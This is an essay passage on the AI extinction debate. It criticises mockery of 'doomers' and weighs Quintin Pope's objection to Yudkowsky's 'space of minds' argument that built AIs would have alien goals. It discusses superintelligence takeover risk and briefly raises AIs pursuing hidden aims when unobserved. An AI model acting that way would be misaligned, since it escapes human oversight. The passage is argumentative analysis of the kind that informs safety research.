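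Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes that point by asking readers to imagine that aviation experts had never studied the risk of drones hitting passenger jets. In this scenario, funding goes instead to recent graduates and oddball drone bloggers, who think deeply about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people until all life is extinct. The story is funny, and partly fair as a complaint about who gets money and influence. Greenwood also wants AI regulated, so mocking doomers does not make a person an accelerationist.

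The story fails as an argument that the danger is imaginary. Nobody is spending billions of dollars to breed dogs with thumbs, whereas several of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. An absurd comparison can refute an argument only if the two cases are alike in the respect that matters. Greenwood's joke doesn't refute any of the four steps of the extinction argument.

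Ridicule by example has a similar weakness, because collecting only the foolish alarms makes the next alarm look foolish too. Andreessen pointed readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about new technology. Jacobs asked in the margin whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome and, if so, where they were in the archive.

Mockery also works best on the most extreme person available, and the label "doomer" then spreads the embarrassment to everyone else it covers. If Yudkowsky's near-certainty means 99 percent, his odds are 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, while Pope's 5 percent is 19 to 1 against. It is strange to use one word for both when their odds differ by a factor of nearly 1,900. Even the psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent sceptic, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

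Insults can also displace the argument. In one exchange, readers had to get through a dispute about manners before they reached the one about AI. Pinker (2026) accepted in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in September, that AI's dangers are real, but suggested that doomerism may be counterproductive. He also denied having made personal attacks and listed his reasons for thinking AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable", and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels.

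### Pope's objection about the space of minds

Quintin Pope disagreed with Yudkowsky as strongly as many of the mockers do, but he went through Yudkowsky's claims from a podcast interview one at a time. In one of them, Yudkowsky pictured the range of possible minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny part of it. In that picture, if AI developers are in effect picking a point from the sphere, they will almost certainly land far from anything human, and the AI's goals will be alien.

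Pope answered that the sphere is the wrong picture, because real data with many dimensions almost never fill the space available to them. A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels, for example, is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Recognisable photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, and nearly every other point looks like static. Pope expects the minds that people can build to be similarly bunched together. He cited one experiment in which parts of separately trained networks worked when researchers joined them, and another in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million.

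He added that AI developers and evolution had arrived at similar methods of learning. Brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of training by reward, called reinforcement learning. The models also learn largely from human-written text. Pope concluded that near-future AIs would be more like people than the sphere suggests.

This is a good objection, because we can infer little about the minds developers will build from the number of conceivable minds. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that similar ways of representing the world don't guarantee similar goals. Two chess players may understand a position in almost the same way and want opposite results. A space of 40 dimensions also isn't necessarily small, since 40 independent yes-or-no settings allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. Pope's comparison with the brain also depends on reward remaining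 a fairly small part of training. If developers rely on reward more heavily, the resemblance to human learning may weaken.

The reply shows only that alien or hostile goals remain possible, so it doesn't restore Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Researchers could still investigate whether models with similar training and internal representations also pursue similar aims when nobody is checking.
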